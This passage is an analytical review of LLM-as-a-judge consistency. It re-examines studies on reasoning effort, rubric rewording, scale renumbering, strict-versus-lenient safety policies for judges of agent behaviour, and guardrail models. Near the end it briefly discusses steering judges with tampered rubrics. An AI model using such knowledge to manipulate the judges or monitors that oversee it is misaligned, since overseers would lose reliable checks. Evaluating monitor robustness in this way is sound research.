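On the easy set, removing the explanation made ten of the thirteen judges less consistent. On the hard set, it made seven less consistent and six more consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation on hard items while some top judges don't, but their figures only loosely support this. GPT-4o-mini, a small model and one of the least consistent judges, improved without an explanation. So did DeepSeek-V3, which Feng and colleagues count among the top models, although only two judges were less consistent than it on the hard set. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model barely changed, while the 30-billion-parameter one,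 which uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, became far less consistent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may instead have changed so little because it is a thinking model and may still think first when told to output only the verdict. For such a judge, the experiment may have removed only the visible explanation. The results for models without a thinking mode are better evidence of the effect of explaining, and they point in both directions.

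In SAGE, inconsistent verdicts fell by 16.1% when a judge wrote its own rubric for a question and used it for every pair of answers. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b also helped, but less. Feng and colleagues think that much of the inconsistency comes from judges applying different standards to different pairs, which a fixed rubric makes less likely. If so, SAGE may overstate how much reasoning would help a judge that already has a detailed rubric, because SAGE's standard prompt lists only broad qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth.

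SAGE also reports that Qwen3-4B's consistency scores hardly changed under other prompts. This is the closest SAGE comes to a test of wording, but it doesn't show that the verdicts stayed the same. A judge could be inconsistent on 39% of pairs under every prompt and still choose different winners from one prompt to the next.

### Raising the effort

A developer who already uses a reasoning-trained judge still has to choose how much reasoning effort to use. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges at low and medium effort, ranging from gpt-oss-120b and Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. For each of 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, the judges saw the correct answer and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer, then decided whether Gemini's was right. Each judge did this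 with three prompts at both effort levels, giving 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort.

Reasoning effort made almost no difference on average. Accuracy was 96.5% at medium effort and 96.4% at low. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it passed a wrong answer, was 69.2% at medium and 66.9% at low. Some models changed more. Qwen 3.8 27B's leniency was 77.6% at medium effort and 50.0% at low, but each figure is based on only about 50 errors, many of them on the same questions.

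The judges were given the correct answer, so extra reasoning could add little. Their verdicts were the same across all 60 combinations on 429 of the 600 items. Reasoning effort may still matter when a judge has to decide for itself whether a long proof is sound.

Averages can also hide verdicts that change in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore report the switch rate, the share of items whose verdict changes when one part of the design changes. They divided the items on which the judges disagreed into 124 "near-agreement" items, where at least 90% of the combinations gave the same verdict, and 47 "ambiguous" items, where fewer did.

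| What changed | All items | Near-agreement items | Ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 4.8% | 13.5% |
| Prompt detail | 2.5% | 5.4% | 17.5% |
| Model | 4.1% | 6.2% | 36.5% |

The experimenters did not correct these rates for noise, because they never sent the same judge an identical prompt twice. If effort has no effect, the whole first row is noise. In that case, changing the prompt altered only about 4% more verdicts on ambiguous items than resending it would have, and half a percent more overall. If effort does have some effect, the noise is smaller and the prompt matters more. The rates are also higher on ambiguous items partly because the experimenters defined that group by how much the judges disagreed.

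Vaugrante and Hagendorff say that the low-effort judges had the same prompt sensitivities as the medium-effort ones. This claim bears most directly on whether reasoning makes a judge steadier, but it has the least published support, because their tables combine the two effort levels when they compare prompts. There could easily be a modest difference in prompt sensitivity between the two levels.

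*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the missing noise baseline for reasoning effort, but it keeps the wording of every criterion fixed. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) graded about 5,000 answer-criterion pairs from nine human-labelled datasets. The datasets range from chemistry answers to learners' essays and chatbot conversations, so grading most of the items is much more subjective than checking an answer against a key.

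High effort didn't make the judges more accurate there either. Accuracy was higher than at the default setting in 12 of the 27 combinations of judge and dataset, and lower in 15. In 23 of the 27, the difference was reliably within five points in either direction. High effort cost 25% more than the default or medium setting for Luna, 33% more for DeepSeek, and more than twice as much for Gemini.

For about a tenth of the material, Rao and Callison-Burch also sent the original prompts again unchanged. Luna's high-effort verdicts matched its original ones about as often as those from this plain rerun did. Gemini's matched 3.0 points less often than its rerun, a real but small difference. Raising the effort therefore changed few verdicts beyond those that would have changed anyway. These results don't conflict with the gains from thinking in the Qwen3 comparisons, because Rao and Callison-Burch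 did not run any judge with reasoning turned off, and turning it on may help far more than raising the effort afterward.

The judges also made much the same mistakes at high effort as at default effort. Rao and Callison-Burch compared them with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities and writes no reasoning. On the seven datasets with graded scales, they took Jev's most confident errors and checked how often the other judges gave the same wrong answer. The judges did so 96% of the time at default effort and 97% at high effort, about twice the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. One explanation they consider is that human raters followed conventions the rubric never stated, which a judge can't recover by thinking longer about the text. Their data don't rule out other causes, such as similar training.

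### Changing the rubric for judges that reason

The same two studies also changed what reasoning judges read. Because every judge in these comparisons reasoned, the results can show whether reasoning is enough to make a judge steady, but not whether it makes a judge steadier.

Renumbering a scale comes closest to an equivalent rewording. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the ten models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521, on scales from 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They converted every rating to the 1-to-7 scale and compared the averages with human ratings. They didn't vary effort in this test. It also has no repeat baseline, but that matters less here than for the switch rates, because random changes mostly cancel out in an average of more than 500 ratings.

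Changing the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Nearly all of the large shifts involved the scale from −3 to 3, and without it the largest was 0.29. A harmless sentence should get −3 for toxicity on that scale, but judges probably rate it too high because 0 looks neutral. On sentiment, where the middle of the scale is neutral, the largest shift from any change of scale was 0.24 points.

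The worst single case was Claude Sonnet 5, whose average toxicity rating under the shortest prompt was 0.76 points away from the human average on the −3 to 3 scale. On the other three scales it was never more than 0.2 points off. Claude Haiku 4.5, a lower-tier model, was never more than 0.33 points off on any scale. This is a clear example of renumbering a scale affecting a stronger reasoning model more than a weaker one, although one awkward scale does not test sensitivity to wording in general. The result is consistent with the deficits that Kim and colleagues found on reversed scales for gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4.

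Describing what each number means in a longer prompt reduced the problem. This is a more practical remedy than extra reasoning, and it suggests that the judges could use the scale correctly once the rubric explained it more fully.

In the task of checking exam answers, longer prompts had a less welcome effect. Leniency fell from 81.3% under the shortest prompt to 73.3% under the middle one and 52.4% under the longest. That sounds as if detailed prompts stopped judges from passing wrong answers. The error counts, out of 12,000 verdicts for each prompt, show that something else accounts for most of it:

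| Prompt | Errors | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction only | 406 | about 330 | about 76 |
| With more instructions and 4 examples | 386 | about 283 | about 103 |
| With principles, steps and 14 examples | 475 | about 249 | about 226 |

With the longest prompt, judges passed a quarter fewer wrong answers but failed three times as many right ones. Compared with the shortest prompt, 2.5% of verdicts changed from pass to fail and only 0.6% changed from fail to pass. Noise is an unlikely cause, because it should produce similar numbers of changes in each direction.

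The longest prompt sets a stricter standard, so these changes aren't evidence of sensitivity to wording. Under that prompt, the judge must check that the reasoning behind an answer is sound, and one critical error makes the whole response false even if the final answer looks plausible. An answer with the right result and a faulty derivation could reasonably pass under the short prompt and fail under the long one. But each item had one correct label for all three prompts, usually the verdict that at least 90% of the 60 combinations gave, so a judge could have been marked wrong for following the stricter rule.

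The judges responded very differently to the stricter prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed about 4 right answers under the shortest prompt and 54 under the longest. GPT-5.6 Terra went from about 9 to 56, while Gemini 3.7 Flash failed about 2 under each. Gemini may have judged the derivations sound, given the new rule little weight, or favoured answers from another Gemini model, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest. All three judges reason, so knowing that a judge reasons does little to help a developer predict how it will react to a more demanding rubric.

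Model choice was the largest source of differences in this task. Two judges that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items, and the gap in leniency between models reached 56.1 points. In the toxicity ratings, changing the scale had a larger average effect than changing the model (0.19 points against 0.15), but only because of the scale from −3 to 3. The best model also depended on the combination of prompt and scale, as expected under the no-trend view. GLM-5.3 agreed best with the human toxicity ratings under four of the twelve combinations but came ninth out of ten under two others.

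A second change of presentation is whether judges see a rubric's criteria one at a time or all together. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this without changing the wording of any criterion, and ran the whole rubric twice to measure noise. Verdicts matched less often between the two arrangements than between the two runs of the whole rubric, by 9.5 points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek.

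DeepSeek's figure is probably too high. The runs with single criteria took place eight days before the others, and DeepSeek reproduced only 80.4% of its verdicts when it was sent an unchanged prompt again after those eight days. Compared with that repeat run, the new arrangement accounts for about 3 points. With this correction, the order of the three judges would fit the idea that judges that reason more are steadier, since Gemini and DeepSeek wrote about six and eight times as many reasoning tokens as Luna in the runs with single criteria. But these are only three models, each from a different developer, and many other differences between them could explain the order.

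### Training a judge to reason

The most direct way to test the effect of reasoning training would be to train a copy of a model to reason, then give the original and the copy the same reworded rubrics. Turning a model's thinking on or off, or changing its effort setting, does not test that effect.

JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues built to test sensitivity to reworded instructions, has a pair that comes near this. Magistral Small is Mistral's reasoning-trained counterpart to Mistral Small. These are the amounts of agreement that each lost under rewording, beyond its own noise:

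| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.088 |
| Mistral Small | 0.114 | 0.126 | 0.114 |

The reasoning model lost more on factuality, less on relevance and about the same on coherence. The two models' average losses over the three tasks were practically identical, at 0.117 and 0.118. This is the only comparison here of how rewording the judge's instructions affects a reasoning model and a similar model without reasoning training, and it shows no benefit from reasoning. But the models may also differ in version and other training, which could hide a real benefit, and one pair of small models is weak evidence about the strongest judges.

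JudgeLRM allows a comparison between more closely matched models, but the test measures sensitivity to answer order rather than rubric wording. The JudgeLRM models are Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason about judgments. Feng and colleagues tested two sizes against the models they started from. They also tested M-Prometheus, a separate family of judges fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 on 480,000 examples of assessments and comparisons. The table gives the share of hard SAGE pairs on which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

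| Size | Original Qwen2.5 | JudgeLRM | M-Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 68.7% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| 7 billion | 81.5% | 64.3% | 52.8% |

Reasoning training made the larger judge more consistent and the smaller one less consistent. Feng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model learned quirks of noisy training data that the larger one was able to avoid. M-Prometheus was much more consistent than JudgeLRM at both sizes. This suggests that training data may matter more than reasoning training, although the two families differ in both data and method.

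These inconsistency rates are also so high that they mostly reflect a preference for one position. A judge that picked evenly at random among "A", "B" and "tie" would be inconsistent on 67% of pairs. The original 7-billion-parameter model was inconsistent more often than that, which is possible only if it tended to choose an answer by its position in the prompt. JudgeLRM-7B had a weaker position preference, but that doesn't show how it would respond to a reworded criterion.

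### Comparing verdicts with and without reasoning

Qwen3's hybrid models would allow a better experiment, because the same weights can judge with thinking on or off. An experimenter could give both modes the same pairs of equivalent rubrics and see in which mode the verdicts change more often. None of the comparisons of thinking modes above did this, and doing it fairly is harder than it looks.

Developers often run thinking models with some randomness. Jayarao and colleagues used the settings recommended for Qwen3, and GPT-5.6 Luna accepts only a temperature of 1. If the non-thinking judge runs at temperature zero, the two modes can score differently on ΔJSS even when rewording has the same effect on both. This is because temperature zero hides shifts that leave the favoured verdict unchanged and magnifies those that reverse it. Which effect is larger depends on how many items are close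 to the threshold between verdicts, so an experimenter can't correct for the difference without knowing how far the items are from that threshold.

Measuring those margins is also harder for a thinking judge. Its reasoning has usually settled the verdict before it writes the letter, so the letter's probability may be near 100% even if another run would have reached the opposite verdict. The experimenter has to run the judge many times and use the share of passes instead. If a judge passes an item in 18 of 20 runs under one wording and 12 of 20 under the other, its pass rate has clearly shifted, although the majority verdict is the same. Running the non-thinking mode the same number of times at the same temperature would make the two modes comparable. These repeated runs take a modest amount of compute for a 4-billion-parameter model but a considerable amount for a frontier one.

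## Telling a real change of rubric from a rewording

Rewording a rubric can't reveal whether a judge ignores it, so a complete test also has to change what the rubric requires. Weng and colleagues did both with the same judges, counting how often verdicts changed when they reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning and when they replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one. Their test is the most direct evidence on whether judges can tell a real change from a rewording, but it shows less about stronger judges than the paper suggests.

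### The policy-invariance test

The judges read records of what an AI agent did and decide whether it behaved safely under a policy with six criteria. The records come from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two public collections with human safety labels. For each record, a GPT-5.4 model rewrote the policy in five ways. The table shows each change applied to a clause that forbids sharing private information without verified authorization.

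| Change | Example | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." | Yes |
| Word choice | "must not share" becomes "is prohibited from disclosing" | Yes |
| Moved exception | The clause first allows sharing with authorization, then calls sharing without it a violation | Yes |
| Softer force | "must not" becomes "should avoid" | No |
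| Safe-first framing | The clause first describes an agent that handles private information properly | No |

When a syntax, word-choice or moved-exception rewrite failed the three annotators' six-point check, GPT-5.4 wrote new versions until all three accepted one. The annotators also found that 30% of the rewrites with softer force or safe-first framing, which were meant to change the rubric's meaning, preserved it on all six points.

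Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one is a much larger edit. Under the strict policy, sharing user data with a third party is unsafe unless the user authorized that exact recipient, and the judge should answer "unsafe" when in doubt. Under the lenient policy, sharing is unsafe only if the user clearly did not authorize the recipient or the disclosure causes significant harm, and the judge should lean toward "safe" in borderline cases. In the hotel example, the agent should fail under the strict policy and pass under the lenient one.

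The judges were four small commercial models and GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, all run at temperature zero. Each judge also ran on the original prompt three times to measure its noise. The excess flip rate is the flip rate after a rewrite minus that noise.

### Flips after equivalent rewrites

These are the excess flip rates for the three changes that preserve meaning, with each judge's noise in the last column:

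| Judge | Syntax | Word choice | Moved exception | All three | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

Moving an exception had the largest effect on Haiku and DeepSeek, which is worrying because people who write policies often move exceptions around. In one case, an agent had republished public-health material from a website. The human label was "safe", and DeepSeek agreed in all three identical runs and after the syntax change. It labeled the agent unsafe after the word-choice change and after the exception was moved, saying the agent had used copyrighted material without permission. The new wording seems to have made DeepSeek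 consider an issue it had passed over before.

The two OpenAI judges look steadiest, but the method probably makes noisy judges like them look steadier than they are. Weng and colleagues take the majority of the three identical runs as a judge's original verdict, and appear to compare each rewrite with that majority, which is less noisy than a single run. Suppose a judge passes an item 90% of the time under any wording. Two identical runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority of three only about 12% of the time. The excess flip rate would then be about −6 percentage points, even though rewording has no effect on this judge.

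Two results fit this explanation. When Weng and colleagues later doubled the number of identical runs to six, which makes the majority more stable, the flip rate before subtracting noise fell slightly for all four small judges. On R-Judge, GPT-5.4-mini had an excess flip rate of −2.9%, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The rewritten policies may have happened to make the judge less noisy, but the subtraction could be too large by up to half of a judge's noise, or about three points for each OpenAI judge. This error would barely affect Haiku or Gemini in this first set of runs.

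The mix of records also favors GPT-5.4-mini. R-Judge supplied 40% of GPT-5.4-mini's records but a quarter of Haiku's and DeepSeek's. On ASSEBench alone, the excess flip rates were nearly equal, at 3.2% for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6% for both Haiku and DeepSeek.

Haiku's excess flip rate was 3.3% on records that people found clear and 4.0% on records they found ambiguous, and DeepSeek's was 3.7% and 3.3%. If wording mattered mainly on unclear items, the rates should have been much higher on the ambiguous records. This counts somewhat against the idea that judges are steady because they find items clear, but the test is weak because a record that is clear to people may be a close call for the judge.

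### Are the two responses comparable?

For the larger edit, Weng and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that judges respond to real changes and empty ones "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart. The first three columns below are excess flip rates, and the last is the share of all verdicts that flipped.

| Judge | Equivalent rewrites | Softer force | Safe-first framing | Strict to lenient |
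|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | −2.5% | 3.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 59.0% |

With noise subtracted, switching from the strict rubric to the lenient one flipped more than four times as many of Gemini's verdicts as equivalent rewrites did, about nine times as many of Haiku's and nearly 20 times as many of DeepSeek's. For each judge, even the most disruptive equivalent rewrite had less than a third of the switch's effect. Of the 516 verdicts that the switch flipped across the five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as intended. None of these judges appears to be steady because it ignores its rubric.

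The claim fits the two smaller edits better, since softer wording and safe-first framing flipped about as many verdicts as equivalent rewrites did. This may be correct, because nearly a third of the smaller edits changed nothing that the annotators could find, and changing "must not" to "should avoid" shouldn't affect the verdict on an agent that helped with a fraud. Showing that a judge missed a small edit would require knowing which verdicts the edit should have changed, but nobody labelled the records under the edited policies.

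Safe-first framing flipped more verdicts to "safe" than to "unsafe" in GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini, and the difference was statistically significant for each. So these judges reacted to the edit, but it is unclear whether they were responding to a change in meaning or only in emphasis.

Judges also reacted to text with no bearing on safety. Weng and colleagues added version numbers, review dates and similar metadata to the policy. Across the four small judges, 35 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe and 8 changed the other way. Random noise wouldn't normally be so lopsided, so the official-looking text probably made the policy seem stricter. But the effect was small. GPT-5.4-mini changed the most, at 10.5% of its verdicts, but it also changed 6.8% when the prompt stayed the same.

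### How many verdicts should have changed?

A flip rate of 70.5% could indicate strong responsiveness, or it could be far too high. ASSEBench provides a rough check. *AgentAuditor* (2025), which introduced the collection, gives each safety record two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. A judge that matched the human labels would change its verdict on every ambiguous record and on none of the clear ones.

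The published percentages imply that the 200 records in the strict-to-lenient test included 150 clear ones and 50 ambiguous ones. The numbers of flips were then:

| Judge | Clear records (150) | Ambiguous records (50) | Share of flips on ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88 | 35 | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 17 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 102 | 39 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 25 | 36% |
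| Matching the human labels | 0 | 50 | 100% |

If a judge changed verdicts at random, 25% of the changes would be on ambiguous records, so three of the four judges did hardly better than chance at changing the verdicts that people changed. Haiku changed too many verdicts on clear records and too few on ambiguous ones. GPT-5.6-sol changed 118 verdicts. If it saw the same mix of records, at least 68 of those changes were on clear ones, even if it changed its verdict on every ambiguous record.

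The test also has a much larger share of ambiguous records than ASSEBench as a whole, where only about 10% are ambiguous. On a representative sample, people's labels would therefore change on about 10% of records when the standard changed. The four judges would change 32% to 69% of their verdicts if they flipped at the rates above.

Weng and colleagues read the results more favourably because all four judges changed a larger share of verdicts on ambiguous records than on clear ones, as a good judge should. However, the gap was 20 percentage points for Gemini and only 3 for Haiku, compared with 100 for the human labels.

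However, the human labels can't show whether the judges applied the policies correctly, because the people who labelled ASSEBench followed its own strict and lenient standards, not the two policies that the judges read. A policy that allows "no exceptions" and makes "unsafe" the default may be much stricter than anything the human labellers applied, in which case a judge would be right to fail many agents that people passed. To settle this, people would have to label the same 200 records under the same two policies. Nearly all the flips go in the expected direction, which shows that judges respond to a more lenient policy, but not that they apply it correctly. A judge that responded only to the stern or relaxed tone could produce the same pattern.

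This result is almost the reverse of Chen and colleagues' finding that judges missed most of the small edits that should have changed their verdicts. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues made minimal changes to the claims under review, while the strict-to-lenient switch changes the threshold language throughout the policy and includes an instruction to be strict or lenient.

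### One frontier judge

Weng and colleagues conclude that capability improves invariance because GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips after equivalent rewrites. It looks steadier than Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, but those models come from other developers. The closest comparison is with GPT-5.4-mini, whose excess flip rate of 1.1% wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero either. On ATBench, a third set of agent records, GPT-5.4-mini's rate was −0.9%, about the same as GPT-5.6-sol's on the main records. A GPT-5.4 model also wrote all the rewrites, and its phrasing may suit other OpenAI models better. GPT-5.6-sol's low excess flip rate could therefore reflect the developer, noise or the source of the rewrites as easily as the judge's strength.

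Switching from the strict rubric to the lenient one flipped 59.0% of GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts and 61.5% of those from GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller related model. The responsiveness view predicts a larger change from the stronger judge, but one pair of models is little evidence against it, and it isn't clear that changing more verdicts would have been better.

The paper also reports a failure in the flagship, which is that 31% of its flips were "unreasonable". Weng and colleagues use this word for flips on clear records after an equivalent rewrite. The figure is a share of flips, not of verdicts, so a judge with only a handful of flips can have a high one. Noise alone would produce a similar figure. Three of the five kinds of rewrite are equivalent, and two thirds of the ASSEBench records in this judge's sample were clear, assuming it had the same mix as Haiku's. Flips scattered at random would therefore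 be unreasonable

3/5 × 2/3 = 40%

of the time. The expected share is somewhat lower if noise is more common on ambiguous records. Equivalent rewrites flipped 5.5% of GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts, while repeating the identical prompt changed 6.3%, so noise can account for all of the flips that the paper calls unreasonable.

This matters because the unreasonable share dominates the paper's overall score, the Policy Invariance Score:

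score = 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U)

Here E is the excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites (or zero if that is negative), D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the intended direction, and U is the share of flips that are unreasonable. Any score below zero counts as zero. GPT-5.6-sol has E = 0 and D = 1, so only U lowers its score, to 0.54, which the paper labels "fragile". GPT-5.4-mini has a U of 18% and scores 0.70. Part of its lead comes from the choice of records, because only half of its ASSEBench records were clear. Random flips would therefore give it a U of 30%, compared with 40% for GPT-5.6-sol.

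The score also ignores how many verdicts the strict-to-lenient switch changes. A judge that changed one verdict out of 200 in the intended direction would get the same D as one that changed 141. A judge that hardly read its rubric could score very well, even though the switch was meant to catch such judges. The separate figures are much more informative than the score.

### Other policies and later runs

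Weng and colleagues repeated the test on the four small judges at a later date, on ATBench, and with a second policy based on ASSEBench's own behaviour categories. For the second policy, they made 750 new rewrites and had annotators check them in the same way. Each cell below gives the excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites, then the flip rate after the strict-to-lenient switch.

| Judge | First runs | Later runs | ATBench | Second policy |
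|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% / 61.5% | 1.1% / 64.0% | −0.9% / 58.7% | 6.1% / 58.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% / 32.0% | 2.9% / 24.0% | 1.9% / 24.7% | 0.5% / 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% / 70.5% | 3.5% / 62.0% | 3.0% / 71.3% | 4.3% / 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% / 35.0% | 3.0% / 38.5% | 1.7% / 24.7% | 1.9% / 46.7% |

Under the second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess flip rate to the highest, and Gemini went from the highest to the second lowest. This is good evidence for the view that invariance shows no trend with judge strength. If the order of the same four judges changes with the policy, a ranking by strength is unlikely to hold across policies either. A developer who wants a steady judge needs to test it on the policy it will apply.

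Gemini's improvement in the later runs is partly due to an increase in noise. Its excess flip rate fell from 7.6% to 3.0%, but its total flip rate, before subtracting noise, fell only from 8.7% to 7.6%. Noise rose from 1.1% to 4.6%, perhaps because Google had updated the model in the meantime. Someone who ran this judge once per record would have seen little improvement.

The strict-to-lenient switch produced a more consistent pattern, with DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini changing more verdicts than Haiku and Gemini in every column. How many verdicts a judge changes when its policy becomes more lenient therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of the judge, while its excess sensitivity to wording depends heavily on the policy. All four are cheap models for high-volume work, so this difference doesn't follow any obvious ranking by strength.

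### Stricter prompts and damaged answers

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* makes a subtler change to the rubric. Five open models compared pairs of answers under the standard, strict and evidence-first rubrics, using 419 pairs from LLMBar and 200 from LLMEval². In one pair, the task is to create an eight-character password and one answer has ten characters, so every version of the rubric should favour the other answer. But if a polished answer contains a factual error and a plainer one doesn't, the strict rubric could rightly reverse the verdict. The study counts any shift as a sign that a verdict is unreliable, so a judge that follows the strict rubric could look worse than one that ignores it.

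Its statistical model is more useful for comparing judges. It describes how strongly judge j prefers answer A on item i under condition c as

log-odds of A = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + noise

where qᵢ is the panel's shared preference on the item, aⱼ is how strongly the judge follows that preference, and bⱼ is the judge's general lean toward A. The change of condition shifts every judge by δ_c and this particular judge by a further κⱼ_c. The first two terms give the judge's margin, and the next two give the effect of the new prompt, so the model separates a judge that finds items clear from one that a new prompt hardly moves.

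The study doesn't show whether stronger judges are less sensitive to rubric wording, because it gives no shifts for individual judges and combines the rubric changes with swaps in the order of the answers. Its statistical model also assumes that a condition shifts a judge equally on every item, so a rewording that pushed half of the items toward A and half toward B would have no measured effect and would end up in the noise term. The study aims to flag verdicts for human review, and its gain there was small. On LLMBar, its risk score ranked a wrong panel verdict as riskier than a right one about 65% of the time, compared with 64% for the best simpler measure.

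Other tests leave the rubric alone and change the answers. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted parts of answers or added irrelevant text, then graded the results on HealthBench and WildBench, two benchmarks that use rubrics. Reversing the meaning lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text lowered them much less, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. The rubric may be the reason, because a judge that ignores irrelevant text is following instructions if no criterion penalizes it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also edits the answers, using paraphrases that should leave a score unchanged and rewrites that should reverse it.

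These tests can show that a judge reads the answer, but it may still neglect the rubric. *RubricRobustness* also reports its main results by benchmark, not by individual judge, so they don't show whether a stronger judge would detect more of the damage.

### Removing one rule and shuffling the rest

A cleaner way to change a rubric's meaning is to delete the rule that an answer breaks, because the correct verdict is then known. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested guardrail models, which are judges that screen conversations against a list of rules. They took conversations that broke a rule, removed only that rule, and measured how often the verdict correctly changed to safe. In a separate test they shuffled the rules, which should not change the verdict.

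| Judge | Correct flips after removing the rule | Same verdict after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 82% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% |

Thinking improved both figures, which is the best evidence here that reasoning can make a judge steadier and also more responsive to its rubric. But the consistency figures aren't corrected for noise, so the thinking judge's verdicts may just vary less from run to run. Also, the correct verdict after removing a rule was always "safe", which favours judges that tend to answer "safe". Such a tendency is unlikely to explain the advantage of thinking, because the thinking judge was much better at detecting violations when it had the full policy.

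DynaGuard is larger than the Qwen judges, and its developers trained it specifically to apply written policies. It was nearly as consistent under shuffling as the thinking judge, but it usually kept calling a conversation unsafe after the relevant rule was gone. It was the most accurate of the three on the original policies, at 82%, so its accuracy and consistency would not have revealed the problem. Li, Zhao and Xiao suggest that its specialized training weakened its ability to reason about the policy. Training a judge to reason doesn't guarantee consistency. GuardReasoner-3B, a guardrail model that writes out its reasoning, gave the same verdict after shuffling only 65.7% of the time, the lowest figure in that test.

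When a rubric consists of specific checks, the judge's strength may matter very little. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus to grade the same reports under six versions of its checklists. Replacing Sonnet with Haiku or Opus left 98.6% to 99.5% of verdicts unchanged. On these checklists, the weakest model also responded to a real change of rubric as fully as the strongest. Several rounds of revision had changed one rubric so much that one of the study's measures fell from between 97% and 100% to the same figure, 5.6%, with all three judges. The three models share a developer, so their agreement is less surprising than it would be across companies.

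## Whether stronger judges are easier to steer with a tampered rubric

According to the responsiveness view, stronger judges follow the rubric more closely and are easier to steer by tampering with it. The evidence for the first claim is mixed, partly because training a judge to apply written policies can matter much more than making it larger. There is less evidence for the second. In the main experiment on tampered rubrics, judges much larger than the one the tampering targeted also lost accuracy, but we can't tell from the experiment's design whether they were easier or harder to steer.

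### A small judge and a reversed criterion

When Bagaria and colleagues reversed the criteria for health answers by Gemma and Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B usually kept its verdict. This looks like a judge that holds to its own standards whatever the rubric says. The full counts suggest a duller explanation, which is that the judge failed nearly everything:

| Verdicts under the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
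|---|---|---|
| Failed both | 824 | 646 |
| Passed both | 8 | 31 |
| Passed one and failed the other | 168 | 322 |

The judge's two verdicts differed for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. Unrelated verdicts with the same pass rates would have differed about as often, for 17.0% and 32.7%, so even the flips are poor evidence that the judge was following the reversed criteria. These totals could hide some real responsiveness if certain answers tend to pass any criterion.

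A judge can also be correct to fail an answer under both the original and the reversed criterion. For example, if the original requires the right starting dose of a drug and the reversed version requires a wrong one, an answer that gives no dose fails both. A perfect judge's flip rate would therefore be below 100%, though probably well above 17%.

Any rubric, tampered or good, would have little effect on a judge like this. The experiment also covers only one small judge, so finding out whether stronger judges follow rubrics more closely requires comparing judges of different strengths.

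### Obedience in stronger judges

An early comparison seemed to show that the strongest judge relied on the rubric least. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2025, gave judges either just the name of a criterion or a full rubric describing each score. These are the correlations with human ratings, averaged over eight datasets:

| Judge | Criterion named | Full rubric | Gain |
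|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.468 | 0.469 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.058 |
| Mistral | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.052 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.367 | 0.334 | −0.033 |

GPT-4-Turbo may not have used the rubric, or it may already have learned what people mean by a coherent story. The rubrics described ordinary ideas of quality, so both explanations predict the same result.

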